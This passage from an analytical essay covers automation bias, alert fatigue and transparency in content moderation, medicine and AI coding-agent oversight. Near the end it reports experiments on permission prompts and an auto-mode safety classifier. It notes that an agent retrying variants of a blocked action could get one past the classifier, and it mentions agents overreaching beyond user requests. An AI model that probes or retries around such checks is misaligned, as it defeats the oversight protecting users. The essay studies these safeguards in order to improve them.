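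Individual users have much less information. *Shedding Light on Shadowbanning* (Nicholas, 2022) reports a survey for the Center for Democracy & Technology in which nearly one in ten American social media users believed a platform had shadowbanned them in the past year. Some of them were probably right, while others may have written posts that few people wanted to read. When platforms demote posts silently, both groups have to guess, and people who wrongly blame the platform may censor themselves to avoid a penalty it never applied.

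### The EU's duty to give reasons

The European Union's Digital Services Act often makes it illegal to restrict content without telling the user. Article 17 requires hosting services, which include social media platforms, to give the affected user a "clear and specific statement of reasons" when they restrict content as illegal or against their rules. The duty explicitly covers demotion as well as removal. The statement must include the facts behind the decision, the rule or law involved, whether the platform used automated means, and how to challenge the decision. The platform must send it no later than when the restriction begins.

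There is an exception for deceptive, high-volume commercial content, such as spam. The argument that notices help people probe the system is strongest here, because a spammer with thousands of accounts could use the notices to adjust the next batch of messages. Spammers also have little legitimate interest in an explanation.

In October 2023, X restricted the visibility of an account belonging to Danny Mekić, a Dutch researcher, after he posted about an EU proposal to combat child sexual abuse material online. An automated system had wrongly connected his post with child sexual exploitation. In July 2024, in *Mekić v X*, the Amsterdam District Court ruled that X had broken its contract with him and had failed to give the reasons that Article 17 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires. The court also ruled that X could not rely on a term that let it limit access to its service at its own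 discretion, because the term was unfair to consumers.

The case shows how a classifier can confuse discussing a danger with taking part in it. A specific explanation would expose that mistake immediately. But the remedy is limited, because Mekić first had to discover the restriction and then go to court, which few people would do over a drop in views.

Article 17 protects people whose content a service restricts. It is a poor fit for the Fable 5 and ChatGPT cases, which involve a chatbot giving someone a worse answer. But the reasons behind the article apply to those cases at least as strongly, because a person may act on a weakened answer.

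### Between silence and full disclosure

A company worried about people probing its classifier might tell users that it has acted but not why. Users could then look for help elsewhere, give the answer less weight or appeal. But the company would lose most of the benefit of staying silent, because a prober mainly needs to know whether a request set off the classifier. Once a company has revealed that, it may as well add a general category such as "cybersecurity", which is especially useful when the cause isn't obvious. For example, Anthropic's classifiers also check files, search results and anything else the model reads, so text that the user never typed can cause a switch.

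Users can have some control as well as a notice. Anthropic lets people turn off automatic switching to a weaker model for Opus 5 and Opus 5.5. A flagged request then pauses the conversation, and the user can edit the message or send it to the weaker model.

Delaying notice would slow probing, because someone who learns the result a week later can't adjust their wording every minute. They could still send a thousand versions at once, so a delay limits the number of rounds more than the amount of information in each. Giving only a weekly total would reveal less, but it wouldn't tell an innocent person which answers to check again, and they might have published the analysis or shipped the code before the notice arrived. For demoted posts, a delay would generally break Article 17, and a news story would be old by the time its author could appeal.

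A company can publish totals to inform the public without helping anyone probe its system. Anthropic's 0.03% figure was one such total, but it failed to reassure people, partly because they couldn't verify it. It would have been more useful with an error rate. If a company reviewed 400 randomly chosen flags and found 20 mistakes, it could report that between about 3% and 8% of its flags were wrong. The Digital Services Act already requires many online services to publish indicators of the accuracy and possible error rate of their automated moderation. Totals still don't help the individual people who were wrongly flagged.

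Opening the logs to independent auditors would make the totals more believable. Auditors could choose their own sample of flagged requests, run them again without the safeguard and measure how much worse the weakened answers were. They would need strict privacy rules, since the logs contain people's private conversations and unpublished work. They would also need the power to have mistakes corrected and the affected people told, because otherwise researchers could go on relying on bad answers even after an audit had found them.

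Totals and audits work best alongside individual notices. They could replace notices for spam, or briefly while a company investigates a serious threat and a notice would warn the suspect. Even then, a company that doesn't want to help should block the request or switch models instead of deliberately weakening the answer. An unexplained error message is frustrating, but a person could unknowingly rely on a weakened answer.

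## When reviewers follow the system too readily

A company that knows its classifier makes mistakes can have a person check each flag before acting on it. This helps only if the reviewer sometimes disagrees with the classifier, and mostly when the classifier is wrong. Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated system instead of other available evidence, whether or not the system raises a flag. It makes such disagreement less likely.

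The bias leads to two kinds of error. In an error of commission (too much compliance), the reviewer acts on a wrong flag, for example by removing a harmless joke that a classifier marked as hate speech. In an error of omission (too much reliance), the reviewer misses a problem because no flag appeared.

Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt reviewed 74 studies of automation bias in 2012, with a focus on healthcare. *A New Argument for No-Fault Compensation in Health Care* says that heavy workloads, complex tasks and time pressure make automation bias more likely, and that no known remedy reliably removes it. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, link it to complacency, or monitoring a system too little, which occurs when other tasks compete for attention. They found both problems in experts and beginners. Lyell and Coiera (2017), in *Automation bias and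 verification complexity*, found that people with only one task are also prone to automation bias if the system's answer is hard to check. A system's judgment about whether a video is fake is often hard to check.

### When following the system is reasonable

Accepting a wrong verdict is sometimes justified. Suppose a detector of AI-made videos is right 95% of the time, and a moderator watching the same videos without it is right 80% of the time. A moderator who accepts every verdict will be wrong about one video in twenty instead of one in five. Accepting a wrong verdict was reasonable if nothing else pointed to the right answer. But if the original footage was on a news agency's site and the moderator didn't bother to look, accepting the verdict was automation bias.

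Counting how often people accept wrong advice overstates their bias toward following the system, because some would have made the same mistake alone. A fairer test compares people who use the system with people who judge the same items without it. Goddard and colleagues pooled studies that allowed this comparison and found that wrong advice raised the risk of a wrong decision by 26%. Researchers can also record people's answers before showing them the advice. *Automated Contouring and Planning in Radiation Therapy* describes a study of a diagnostic system in which clinicians abandoned a correct decision for wrong advice in 6% of cases.

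Even when reviewers have good reason to trust the system, their trust can make the review pointless. If the moderator in the example accepts every verdict, the platform pays for a check that never changes the outcome.

### Wrong flags and missing flags in radiology

Some of the most detailed evidence comes from radiology, where biopsies and later scans show who was right. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale for how suspicious an image looks. The radiologists believed an AI had suggested a rating for each image. The first 10 suggestions were correct, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

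| Radiologists' experience | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The radiologists never rated the images without suggestions, so the gap between the columns combines the benefit of right suggestions with the harm of wrong ones. As *Augmentation or erosion?* points out, the AI was simulated, so the figures can't be applied directly to a working product. The radiologists rejected about a fifth of the right suggestions, so they weren't following the AI blindly. If the rates in the table held for the last 40 images, inexperienced radiologists rated about 62% of them correctly and very experienced ones about 71%, compared with the 70% someone would have scored by copying every suggestion.

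In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers each examined 20 brain scans twice, once with an AI and once without. When the AI marked an aneurysm that wasn't there, inexperienced readers rated the scan "unremarkable" in only 7 of 30 readings, compared with 19 of 30 for the same scans without the AI. Very experienced readers did so in 19 of 30 readings both times.

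Experience may offer less protection when the AI misses something. In *Automation bias in action*, Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026) tested ten readers from Britain's breast screening programme, who had a median of 14 years' experience. They read 60 mammograms without AI, then again with it six weeks later. The researchers deliberately included 14 cancers that the AI had missed and 14 healthy cases that it had flagged. The readers caught a median of 71% of the missed cancers without the AI, but only 39% with it.

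The false alarms did not have this effect. Readers correctly cleared 39% of the wrongly flagged cases with the AI, up from 21% without it. The AI gave each marked region a suspicion score out of 100, and low scores may have reassured readers. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* shows a healthy case in which the marked regions scored 35, 35 and 10. Six of the ten readers wrongly marked something as suspicious on their own, but only two did so with the AI.

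The researchers recommend that AI vendors reduce misses without adding marks, because readers took longer when there were more marks. These aims conflict unless the classifier improves.

Reviewers sometimes defer less to a machine than to a colleague. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* (Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues, 2026), four radiologists checked mammograms that either an AI or another radiologist had already read. When the first reading was wrong, their odds of correcting it were about twice as high if it came from the AI. They also corrected more errors when they knew whether the first reader was an AI or a person (19.1% versus 13.6%).

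Most of the extra corrections were to false alarms. Across both kinds of first reader, the second readers overturned 193 of 394 false alarms and found 20 of 52 missed cancers. This fits the results from the British readers. A mark gives a reviewer something specific to examine and reject, while a missed cancer could be anywhere in the image.

### Content moderators and classifier verdicts

There is less evidence about professional content moderators, although they make most of the decisions in some areas. *HateBuffer* (2025) reports that X automatically handled only 0.25% of posts flagged for hate speech in 2024, and that the vast majority needed human moderators.

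Google tested a language model in a real moderation queue, where about 90% of users' reports were wrong. In one trial, described in *Supporting Human Raters with the Detection of Harmful Content* (2024), the system highlighted the keywords behind the model's verdict for moderators who had opted in. Compared with the previous two weeks, the share of violations that moderators caught and the share of their violation decisions that were right both rose by 9 to 11 percentage points. These results are encouraging, but the trial had no control group and did not isolate cases where the model was wrong. If the model misses a threat, highlighting words elsewhere in the post could draw a moderator's attention away from it.

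Google also estimated that, by removing reports unlikely to be right, the model could cut the queue by 41.5% while keeping 95.1% of the content that really broke the rules. In the sample of 2,700 reports, it would remove about 1,120. If one report in ten was right, about 13 of those removed would be real violations. Even perfectly careful moderators could not correct these mistakes, because they would never see the reports.

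The effort needed to disagree also matters. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,784 people labeled data with the help of AI suggestions. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when the correction took extra work, or when they viewed AI more favorably. A review tool that requires one click to agree and five to disagree therefore pushes reviewers toward agreeing.

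### Deciding before seeing the verdict

Hiding the classifier's verdict until reviewers have made their own judgment could keep it from shaping their first impression. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested this and two similar designs on 199 people. Participants looked at photographs of meals and replaced the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time.

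In the simple designs, people saw the AI's suggestion and its reasons immediately. One of the other three designs showed the suggestion only after people had made their own decision, which they could then change. Another showed it only if they clicked a button, and the third made them wait 30 seconds for it. Buçinca and colleagues call these three designs "cognitive forcing functions" because they are meant to make people think before accepting advice.

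| Design | Found the right ingredient, all meals | Found it when the AI was wrong | Followed the AI when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 42% | 49% | – |
| Suggestion shown immediately | 56% | 8% | 64% |
| Cognitive forcing | 57% | 27% | 48% |

When the AI was wrong, people who saw its suggestion immediately did 41 points worse than people without it. Cognitive forcing designs, such as having people decide before seeing the suggestion or wait briefly for it, roughly halved that loss. The three designs tested did not differ significantly, so the experiment does not show that deciding first works better than a short delay.

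Cognitive forcing did not improve overall accuracy, though, which suggests that it also led people to reject some good advice. Judging from the averages, when the AI's suggestion was correct, people found the right ingredient about 72% of the time if they saw the suggestion immediately and about 67% with forcing. With the same rates, overall accuracy would have been about 4 points lower with forcing if the AI had been wrong only one time in twenty. These rough figures suggest that cognitive forcing is most useful when the system is often wrong or its mistakes are especially harmful.

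Participants rated the forcing designs as more complex than the simple ones (2.95 versus 2.64 out of 5) but not more difficult. They liked and trusted the forcing designs slightly less, though these differences could be due to chance. People who liked or trusted a design more tended to do worse when its advice was wrong, so a reviewer's satisfaction is a poor guide to how well a review tool works.

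The benefit was also larger among people who enjoy demanding mental tasks. When the AI was wrong, cognitive forcing raised the share of them who chose both the right ingredient and the best replacement from 2% to 11%. Among the others, the share rose only from 3% to 6%, which could be chance. The study took about 15 minutes, so it can't show whether moderators who had to enter a first answer for every post would still think carefully after weeks, or whether some would click anything to reveal the verdict.

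### Showing confidence and reasons

Dratsch told the Radiological Society of North America that showing the probability of each output could reduce automation bias. The evidence for this is mixed. In one of the simple designs that Buçinca and colleagues tested, people saw the AI's confidence whenever the AI was uncertain, but they did no better than people who saw only its reasons. A confidence display can help when it separates right verdicts from wrong ones, as earlier experiments showed, but only if reviewers act on it.

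Reasons may work better if they do not all support one answer. *AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance* (Sekwenz, Biswas and colleagues, 2026) asked 450 people in Germany to report illegal posts on an imitation social media site and choose the law each post broke. One group had no AI help. For the second group, the AI highlighted one law and gave a short reason. For the third, it listed arguments for and against several laws without selecting any. Each person with AI help reported one post the AI got right and one it got wrong.

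When the AI was wrong, 74% of people who saw both sides chose the correct law, compared with 46% of those who saw a single recommendation. When the AI was right, people who saw the recommendation did slightly better (87% compared with 82%), but that difference could be due to chance. They also took less time, with a median of 204 seconds compared with 236. If both differences in accuracy are real, showing both sides leads to more correct reports overall when the AI is wrong more than about one time in seven.

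The layout for both sides also removed the preselected answer, which may explain some of the improvement. But people's written explanations were no better, and they were no less likely to ask for severe action when the AI had suggested an overly broad law. The participants were members of the public, and professional moderators might respond differently.

### When a person and a system do better together

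Many studies test whether a system helps people do better than they would alone. A company deciding whether to add a reviewer also needs to know whether the reviewer and the system together do better than the system alone. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) addresses both questions by combining 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023.

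On average, people working with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI. The combination beat both when people were better than the AI, but did worse than the AI when the AI was better. For example, in an experiment on identifying birds, people were right 81% of the time, the AI 73% and the combination 90%. When the task in the same experiment was to spot fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time, the AI 73% and the combination 69%.

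A simple model shows why a good system is hard to improve. Suppose that a system's verdicts are right with probability *a*, and that a reviewer overturns a share *c* of the wrong verdicts and a share *d* of the right ones. Then

accuracy after review = *a*(1 − *d*) + (1 − *a*)*c*

and review improves accuracy only if

*c* / *d* > *a* / (1 − *a*)

In the study by Sossavi and colleagues, 75% of first readings were right. The second readers overturned 48% of the wrong readings and 5% of the right ones, so accuracy rose to 83%. If 95% of the first readings had been right, the same overturn rates would have lowered accuracy to about 92%.

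The condition is much easier to meet for flagged items than for unflagged ones. In the earlier screening example, 16% of flags were right, so a reviewer improves accuracy even if they are only about one fifth as likely to overturn a wrong flag as a right one. Almost any attentive person could do that. But 99.95% of unflagged items were safe, so a reviewer would have to be about 2,000 times as likely to flag a missed danger as a safe item to improve accuracy. The formula counts both errors equally, so checking unflagged items can still be worthwhile if a miss is far worse than a false alarm.

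Vaccaro and colleagues found no significant effect from showing the AI's confidence or explanations. That result is an average over many kinds of display, so a well-designed one could still help. The researchers suggest paying more attention to how people and AI divide the work. In more than 95% of the systems they studied, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output.

Later research supports trying other arrangements. Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes a study of more than 40,000 diagnoses for about 2,100 written cases. Combining diagnoses from people and AI models was more accurate than relying on either group alone, because they made different mistakes. The people and models answered separately, so the AI could not influence the people. A platform could similarly collect the moderator's judgment and the classifier's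 output independently, then send disagreements to a second moderator.

Showing people the AI's output can also help. RSNA's *AI Helps Radiologists Spot More Lesions in Mammograms* (2025) reports on a study in which radiologists detected breast cancer more accurately with AI support. The support probably helped because the AI was usually right, whereas the British study deliberately included many AI mistakes.

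### Does human review make a flag safe?

Companies and regulators often treat a final human decision as a safeguard, but reviewers can only catch dangerous items that reach them. If a platform sends moderators only flagged posts, they can correct false alarms but not misses. In the screening example, even perfect reviewers would not catch any of the five dangers the system missed.

The reviewer must also be able to recognize the classifier's mistakes. A 2024 statement by five radiology societies, *Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology*, notes that recent studies question whether people and AI will catch each other's errors. In content moderation, the right answer may be unclear. *Venire* (Koshy, 2024) describes moderators disagreeing with one another at "modest, but concerning rates", and tests a system that sends a panel the posts they are most likely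 to disagree about. This made decisions more consistent, though they could still be wrong.

The mammogram studies show that even a reviewer who could spot a mistake may not look for it. A reviewer who does spot one also needs the time and authority to overrule the system. A moderator whose manager rewards speed, or questions every disagreement with the classifier, has good reason to agree with it. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) therefore treats oversight as a problem of organizational design first and interface design second.

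Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires companies to design high-risk AI systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, interpret their output, and override or stop them. These people must also be able to "remain aware" of automation bias, the tendency to follow a system too readily. The Act's high-risk categories include some medical devices and systems that watch for cheating during exams, but not ordinary content moderation or chatbot refusals.

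Awareness is probably the weakest of these protections. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* describes research in which clinicians reading chest X-rays followed wrong advice even after being told that the system was unreliable. In the earlier experiment with city photographs, warning people that the AI was overconfident did not improve their results either. Being able to override a system is more useful, but only when the reviewer notices that something is wrong.

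Article 14 does not set a minimum share of errors that reviewers must catch. A company could measure the share its own reviewers catch by mixing items with known answers into the normal queue. If reviewers overturned 60 of 100 planted wrong flags, the true rate at which they overturn wrong flags would probably be between 50% and 69%. The company should also plant dangerous items without flags, and correct flags to check how often reviewers overturn them by mistake. A test with only wrong flags would not have revealed the fall from 71% to 39% among the British mammogram readers.

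## When reviewers stop attending to alerts

Alert fatigue is the decline in attention that follows many alerts, most of them false or unimportant. After enough alerts, many people stop reading them and click whatever makes them go away. In a hospital that click usually dismisses a warning, but in a programming tool it usually approves a command. Alert fatigue differs from following the system too readily, because a reviewer who does that may still be reading what the system shows.

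### What causes alert fatigue

Reviewers may ignore alerts because the alerts have low predictive value and are rarely worth reading. They may also become habituated, responding less to a prompt because they have seen it so often, or they may have too much other work. These causes have different remedies, so a more accurate classifier does little for an overworked nurse, and more staff won't reduce false alarms.

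Ancker, Edwards and colleagues looked for these causes in the records of 112 primary care clinicians in and around New York (*Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, 2017). Over three and a half years, the clinicians received about 1.27 million reminders about recommended care, such as vaccinations, and 326,000 warnings about drug interactions and allergies. The typical clinician accepted 19% of the reminders and almost none of the drug warnings.

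Each additional reminder per visit was associated with a 30% lower chance that a clinician would accept any given reminder. Acceptance also fell by 10% for every five-percentage-point rise in the share of reminders that repeated an earlier one for the same patient in the same year. Clinicians who saw more patients were no less likely to accept reminders.

If the extra reminders caused that drop, they reduced the total number of reminders that clinicians accepted. A clinician who gets three reminders per visit and accepts 20% of them accepts 0.6 per visit. With four reminders, acceptance would fall to 14%, or 0.56 per visit, and with five to about 10%, or 0.49. But the records can't establish the cause. Clinicians who got more drug warnings per visit were more likely to accept reminders, which we wouldn't expect if simple overload were the cause.

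The evidence on habituation is mixed. Acceptance of six new reminders did not decline over the following months, but Ancker and colleagues cite another study in which responses to alerts about recruiting patients for a clinical trial fell from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks. Workload may also matter more than their results suggest, because annual visit counts don't measure how rushed someone was at a given moment. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners decide what to let AI agents do, participants described clicking through familiar prompts and sometimes skipping review under time pressure.

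### Sensible neglect and lapsed attention

Ignoring alerts can be reasonable. If checking an alert takes two minutes and catching a real problem saves an hour of work, checking is worthwhile only when more than one alert in thirty is right. Ignoring alerts that are right less often than that is rational neglect. It differs from lapsed attention, in which a reviewer misses an alert they would have acted on if they had read it.

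People adjust to how often alarms are right. *Is Operators' Compliance with Alarm Systems a Product of Rational Consideration?* (Wiczorek and Manzey, 2010) reports an experiment in which 56 people in a simulated chemical plant were given an alarm that was right 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the time, depending on their group. The two groups with the most reliable alarms answered over 90% of them. The other groups answered alarms about as often as they believed the alarms were right. People's stated trust did not explain this pattern. It was lowest for the alarm that was right half the time, probably because that alarm was the hardest to predict.

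Answering alarms in proportion to their reliability (probability matching) isn't the best strategy. But the participants were responding to the quality of the alarm, and urging the 10% and 30% groups to answer more alarms would have made their results worse. A clinician quoted in *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* describes where this process ends: "we don't rely on those alerts, so there's no fatigue involved there".

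Even when ignoring alerts is sensible on average, reviewers who do it miss true ones. In most statistics, their neglect also looks the same as good judgment. In the earlier screening example, 84% of the 590 flags are false, so a perfect reviewer would dismiss those. A reviewer who dismissed 84% at random would have the same dismissal rate but would act on only about 15 of the 95 real dangers.

### How often doctors override drug alerts

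Hospitals have years of data on this problem, because prescribing software warns doctors about allergies, doses and drug interactions. Poly, Islam and colleagues (2020), in *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, reviewed 23 studies and found that doctors overrode between 46% and 96% of alerts. In the same studies, the share of overrides judged appropriate ranged from 29% to 100%, so a high override rate is not enough to prove alert fatigue, although people often quote it as proof. Overrides of allergy alerts were mostly justified (63% to 100%), but the range for drug interactions was 0% to 95%, too wide for an average to mean much.

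Doctors often wrote that they would monitor the patient, or that the patient had tolerated the drug before. Both are reasons to override a correct alert, and the classifier may have no data on either.

*Overall performance of a drug–drug interaction clinical decision support system* reports that doctors at a large teaching hospital overrode 88% of 38,409 alerts that the software rated "very severe". Pharmacists reviewed some of these overrides and recommended a change in only 3.2% of them. One pair of blood thinners produced half of all the alerts. Much of the doctors' apparent inattention was probably a response to a badly designed alert.

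*Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* examined 496 overrides by the 62 primary care providers who overrode drug interaction alerts most often. The study's reviewers judged 68% of the overrides appropriate. The remaining 158 exposed patients to risks that included sharp falls in blood pressure and damage to the heart. These overrides happened even though the software had already filtered out many unimportant warnings.

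### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and early treatment saves lives. Epic Systems, whose record-keeping software many American hospitals use, sells a model that scores each patient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes. In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021), University of Michigan researchers tested the model on 38,455 hospitalizations, 7% of which involved sepsis. The model raised alerts for 18% of all hospitalizations but missed 67% of the sepsis cases.

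The University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* reports that only 12% of the patients the tool flagged had sepsis, so staff would have to examine eight to find one. Many of those with sepsis were already getting treatment. The tool flagged 183 patients with sepsis who had not received antibiotics in time, or one for every 38 hospitalizations with an alert.

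Epic replied that the researchers had chosen a low threshold, suited to a rapid response team that wants to check many patients, and that ward doctors and nurses should have a higher one (Jercich, *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*). Epic is right that different teams can handle different numbers of alerts. But the model missed 67% of cases at the low threshold, and a higher one would have missed more. The model had only a 63% chance of ranking a patient with sepsis above one without it, and no threshold can make up for that.

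*Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* reports that the Michigan hospital had already paused its alerts in April 2020, a few weeks after its first COVID-19 patient, because nurses said they were getting too many. The mix of patients had changed, which can change the number of alerts even when the threshold stays the same.

Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 hospital visits at four health systems. It was much better at separating patients with sepsis from those without, scoring 0.82 to 0.92 on a measure where the original had scored 0.63 at Michigan. At a threshold that caught 60% of cases, 13% to 26% of flagged visits involved sepsis, compared with 7% to 14% for the original model at the same hospitals.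 Because sepsis is uncommon, 74% to 87% of the visits flagged by the new version were still false alarms.

The burden also depends on what counts as an alert. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, studied the second version at three hospitals in the Boston area. Counting each hospitalization once, they found six false alerts for every true one. They found 24 for every true one when they assessed the model's predictions hour by hour, which is closer to what a nurse on the ward would see. A vendor could truthfully quote the lower ratio even though hospital staff would experience the higher one.

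### Anthropic's test of permission prompts

People who review the actions of AI coding agents now face the same problem. Claude Code prompts the user to approve a command before it runs. In August 2026, Anthropic published an experiment that measured how well these prompts work.

The company hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor. The testers knew they were in a coding study but not which behavior it measured, and they worked in a test environment. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only the displayed text changed, so nothing harmful ran if the tester approved it.

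| | Blocked | Approved | Share blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testers | 143 | 910 | 13.6% |
| Classifier, same commands | 937 | 116 | 89% |

Testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The classifier's block rate did not change with session length. The classifier blocked 800 commands that a tester had approved, while testers blocked six that the classifier had allowed.

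People may catch little of what a classifier misses. Testers stopped about 5% of the 116 dangerous commands that the classifier allowed. Adding the testers' review to the classifier would have raised the share of dangerous commands blocked from 89.0% to 89.6%.

Anthropic also reports that in ordinary use people approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents before starting a task. The 97% alone is weak evidence of carelessness, because a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9% of prompts if only one command in a thousand were dangerous. The rejected plans show that the same users will say no, though someone may reject a plan because they want a different feature, not because they spotted a danger. A plan also covers a whole task in one decision, and people can understand it without decoding a shell command.

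Many users no longer see the prompts. By June 2026, 62% had switched off permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with checks switched off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyzed 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that weaknesses in user review contributed to 105. In 80 of these, users had set the agent to run without asking, and in 31, the prompt gave them too little information to judge the request. For example, a request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but the script could do anything.

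### How far the result applies

Anthropic sells Claude Code and was about to make the classifier its default, so it had an interest in the result. The testers also had little to lose, because they were paid to finish tasks in a disposable environment and were not working on their own code. They may reasonably have approved whatever appeared. People guarding their own files might do better, although they would also have deadlines.

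Fatigue during the session explains only part of the failure. Even early on, testers approved about 83% of the dangerous commands. They may have arrived with the habit of clicking "approve", or they may not have understood the commands. The fall in rejections from 17% to 5% might not be entirely due to fatigue, because people who click quickly probably reach 50 prompts more often.

The planted commands were also easier to judge than many real ones. The classifier missed 11% of them, compared with 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone too far. A comparison that uses only dangerous commands also doesn't measure false alarms, so a program that blocked everything would have scored 100%. Anthropic separately reports a false-alarm rate of 0.4%, which shows that its classifier doesn't block everything, but that figure comes from the company's own employees.

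Anthropic's evidence from real use supports the same conclusion. Among sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those using the classifier. A model graded the sessions, and users had chosen their own mode, so the two groups may have differed in other ways. Willison accepts that constant approval requests make people careless, but points out that the classifier still missed 11% of the planted commands. He also wants more independent confirmation of Anthropic's separate claims about resistance to malicious instructions hidden in web pages and files.

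People did much better in an independent experiment under different conditions. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, asked 113 people from outside the software industry to supervise a simulated assistant handling a day of email and travel. Seven of its 18 actions went beyond what the user had requested, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 lounge pass. People who had to approve every action blocked 60% of those seven. The prompts used plain language, the session was short, and more than a third of the actions should have been refused.

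Yan's second group got only ten prompts, because a model had approved the other eight actions. The ten included all seven overreaching actions, so 70% of the prompts were worth refusing, but people blocked only 54% of those actions. Getting fewer and better prompts did not make them stricter. Some probably wanted the extra help, since 84% let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight. A third group wrote rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each kind of action. They chose "ask" for 81% of the rules, then approved two thirds of the overreaching actions they were asked about.

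Knowing about the risks doesn't seem to make reviewers much more careful. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, 61% often approved some kinds of action without looking closely, compared with 67% of less careful reviewers, a difference that could be due to chance. Among developers who had heard of security incidents or worrying practices involving agents, 70% did this, compared with 43% of those who had not. Developers who inspected the exact changes to the code were more careful with several kinds of risky action, perhaps because they had something concrete to check.

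### Working out an alert budget

An alert budget is the number of alerts that reviewers have time to examine properly. At two minutes each, the 590 flags in the screening example take almost 20 hours. If the reviewers have six hours, they can examine about 180. If they took the flags in no particular order, they would find about 29 of the 95 flagged dangers. If they tried to get through all 590, they would have 37 seconds for each.

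Raising the threshold produces fewer flags but misses more risky items. The table assumes that the scores of safe and risky items each follow a bell curve with the same spread, and that reviewers recognize every risky item they examine.

| False-alarm rate | Flags | Review time | Dangers found | Dangers missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 590 | 19.7 hours | 95 | 5 |
| 2% | 287 | 9.6 hours | 89 | 11 |
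| 1% | 182 | 6.1 hours | 83 | 17 |

With six hours available, reviewers find 83 dangers at the highest threshold instead of 29. The 408 flags it removes include only 12 real dangers, and finding each of those would take more than an hour of review. The extra review could still be worthwhile if the danger is serious, but only if someone has time to do it.

*Prospective evaluation of an automated method to identify patients with severe sepsis* describes an alert whose developers deliberately accepted some missed cases to avoid alert fatigue. An earlier tool had produced so many false alarms that clinicians disengaged. The threshold the developers chose for the new alert caught 76% of cases, just short of their 80% target.

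Ranking keeps the low threshold but puts the highest scores at the top of the queue. In six hours, reviewers would find the same 83 dangers, and on a quiet day they could go further down the list. But the same kinds of item always end up at the bottom. If the classifier underrates threats written in slang, for instance, reviewers may never reach them. Ranking also requires items that can wait, so it suits posts and accounts better than commands from an agent, which cannot continue until someone decides.

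Grouping combines related flags into one decision. If the 495 false alarms came in sets of three with the same cause, and the 95 real dangers came one at a time, reviewers would have 260 decisions to make and would need under nine hours. Hospitals have many alerts they could group. In the study by Ancker and colleagues, about a quarter of the reminders and nearly a third of the drug warnings were repeats for the same patient within a year.

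A real danger can arrive in a group of alerts that someone has already dismissed. Hospitals often mute further alerts about a patient for some hours after the first. Wong and colleagues found that muting for eight hours greatly reduced the number of sepsis alerts, but most of the remaining alerts were still false. When Tuttle and colleagues simulated the same rule, the model's ability to tell which patients would develop sepsis fell from 0.62 to 0.53, where 0.5 is chance. They think that early false alarms silenced later alerts about patients who were by then becoming ill. A safer rule might allow another alert if the score rises sharply or new evidence appears, though neither study tested one.

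### Blocking first and asking later

Claude Code's auto mode replaces most prompts with automatic blocks. After a block, the agent usually finds a safer way to continue or asks the user for permission. Three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, bring back manual approval, or stop the process if no user is present. According to *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), by November 2026 interactive sessions on every plan started in auto mode, except in a configuration that handles medical data.

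Reaching that limit is much more informative than an ordinary prompt. At a false-alarm rate of 0.4%, an agent would take about 5,000 harmless actions to accumulate twenty mistaken blocks. Three in a row would almost never happen if mistakes were independent, but they aren't, because a classifier that wrongly blocks an upload will probably block the next attempt too. A return to manual approval therefore tends to mean that the agent keeps trying something risky or that the classifier keeps misclassifying the task, and a person can help in either case.

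But the rule counts only blocked actions, so a dangerous action the classifier allows never triggers it. The rule also gives the agent several attempts. If the classifier missed 17% of dangerous actions and each attempt were independent, an agent that tried three versions of the same action would get at least one through 43% of the time. The real figure should be lower, since similar attempts usually get similar verdicts and the agent has instructions not to work around a block.

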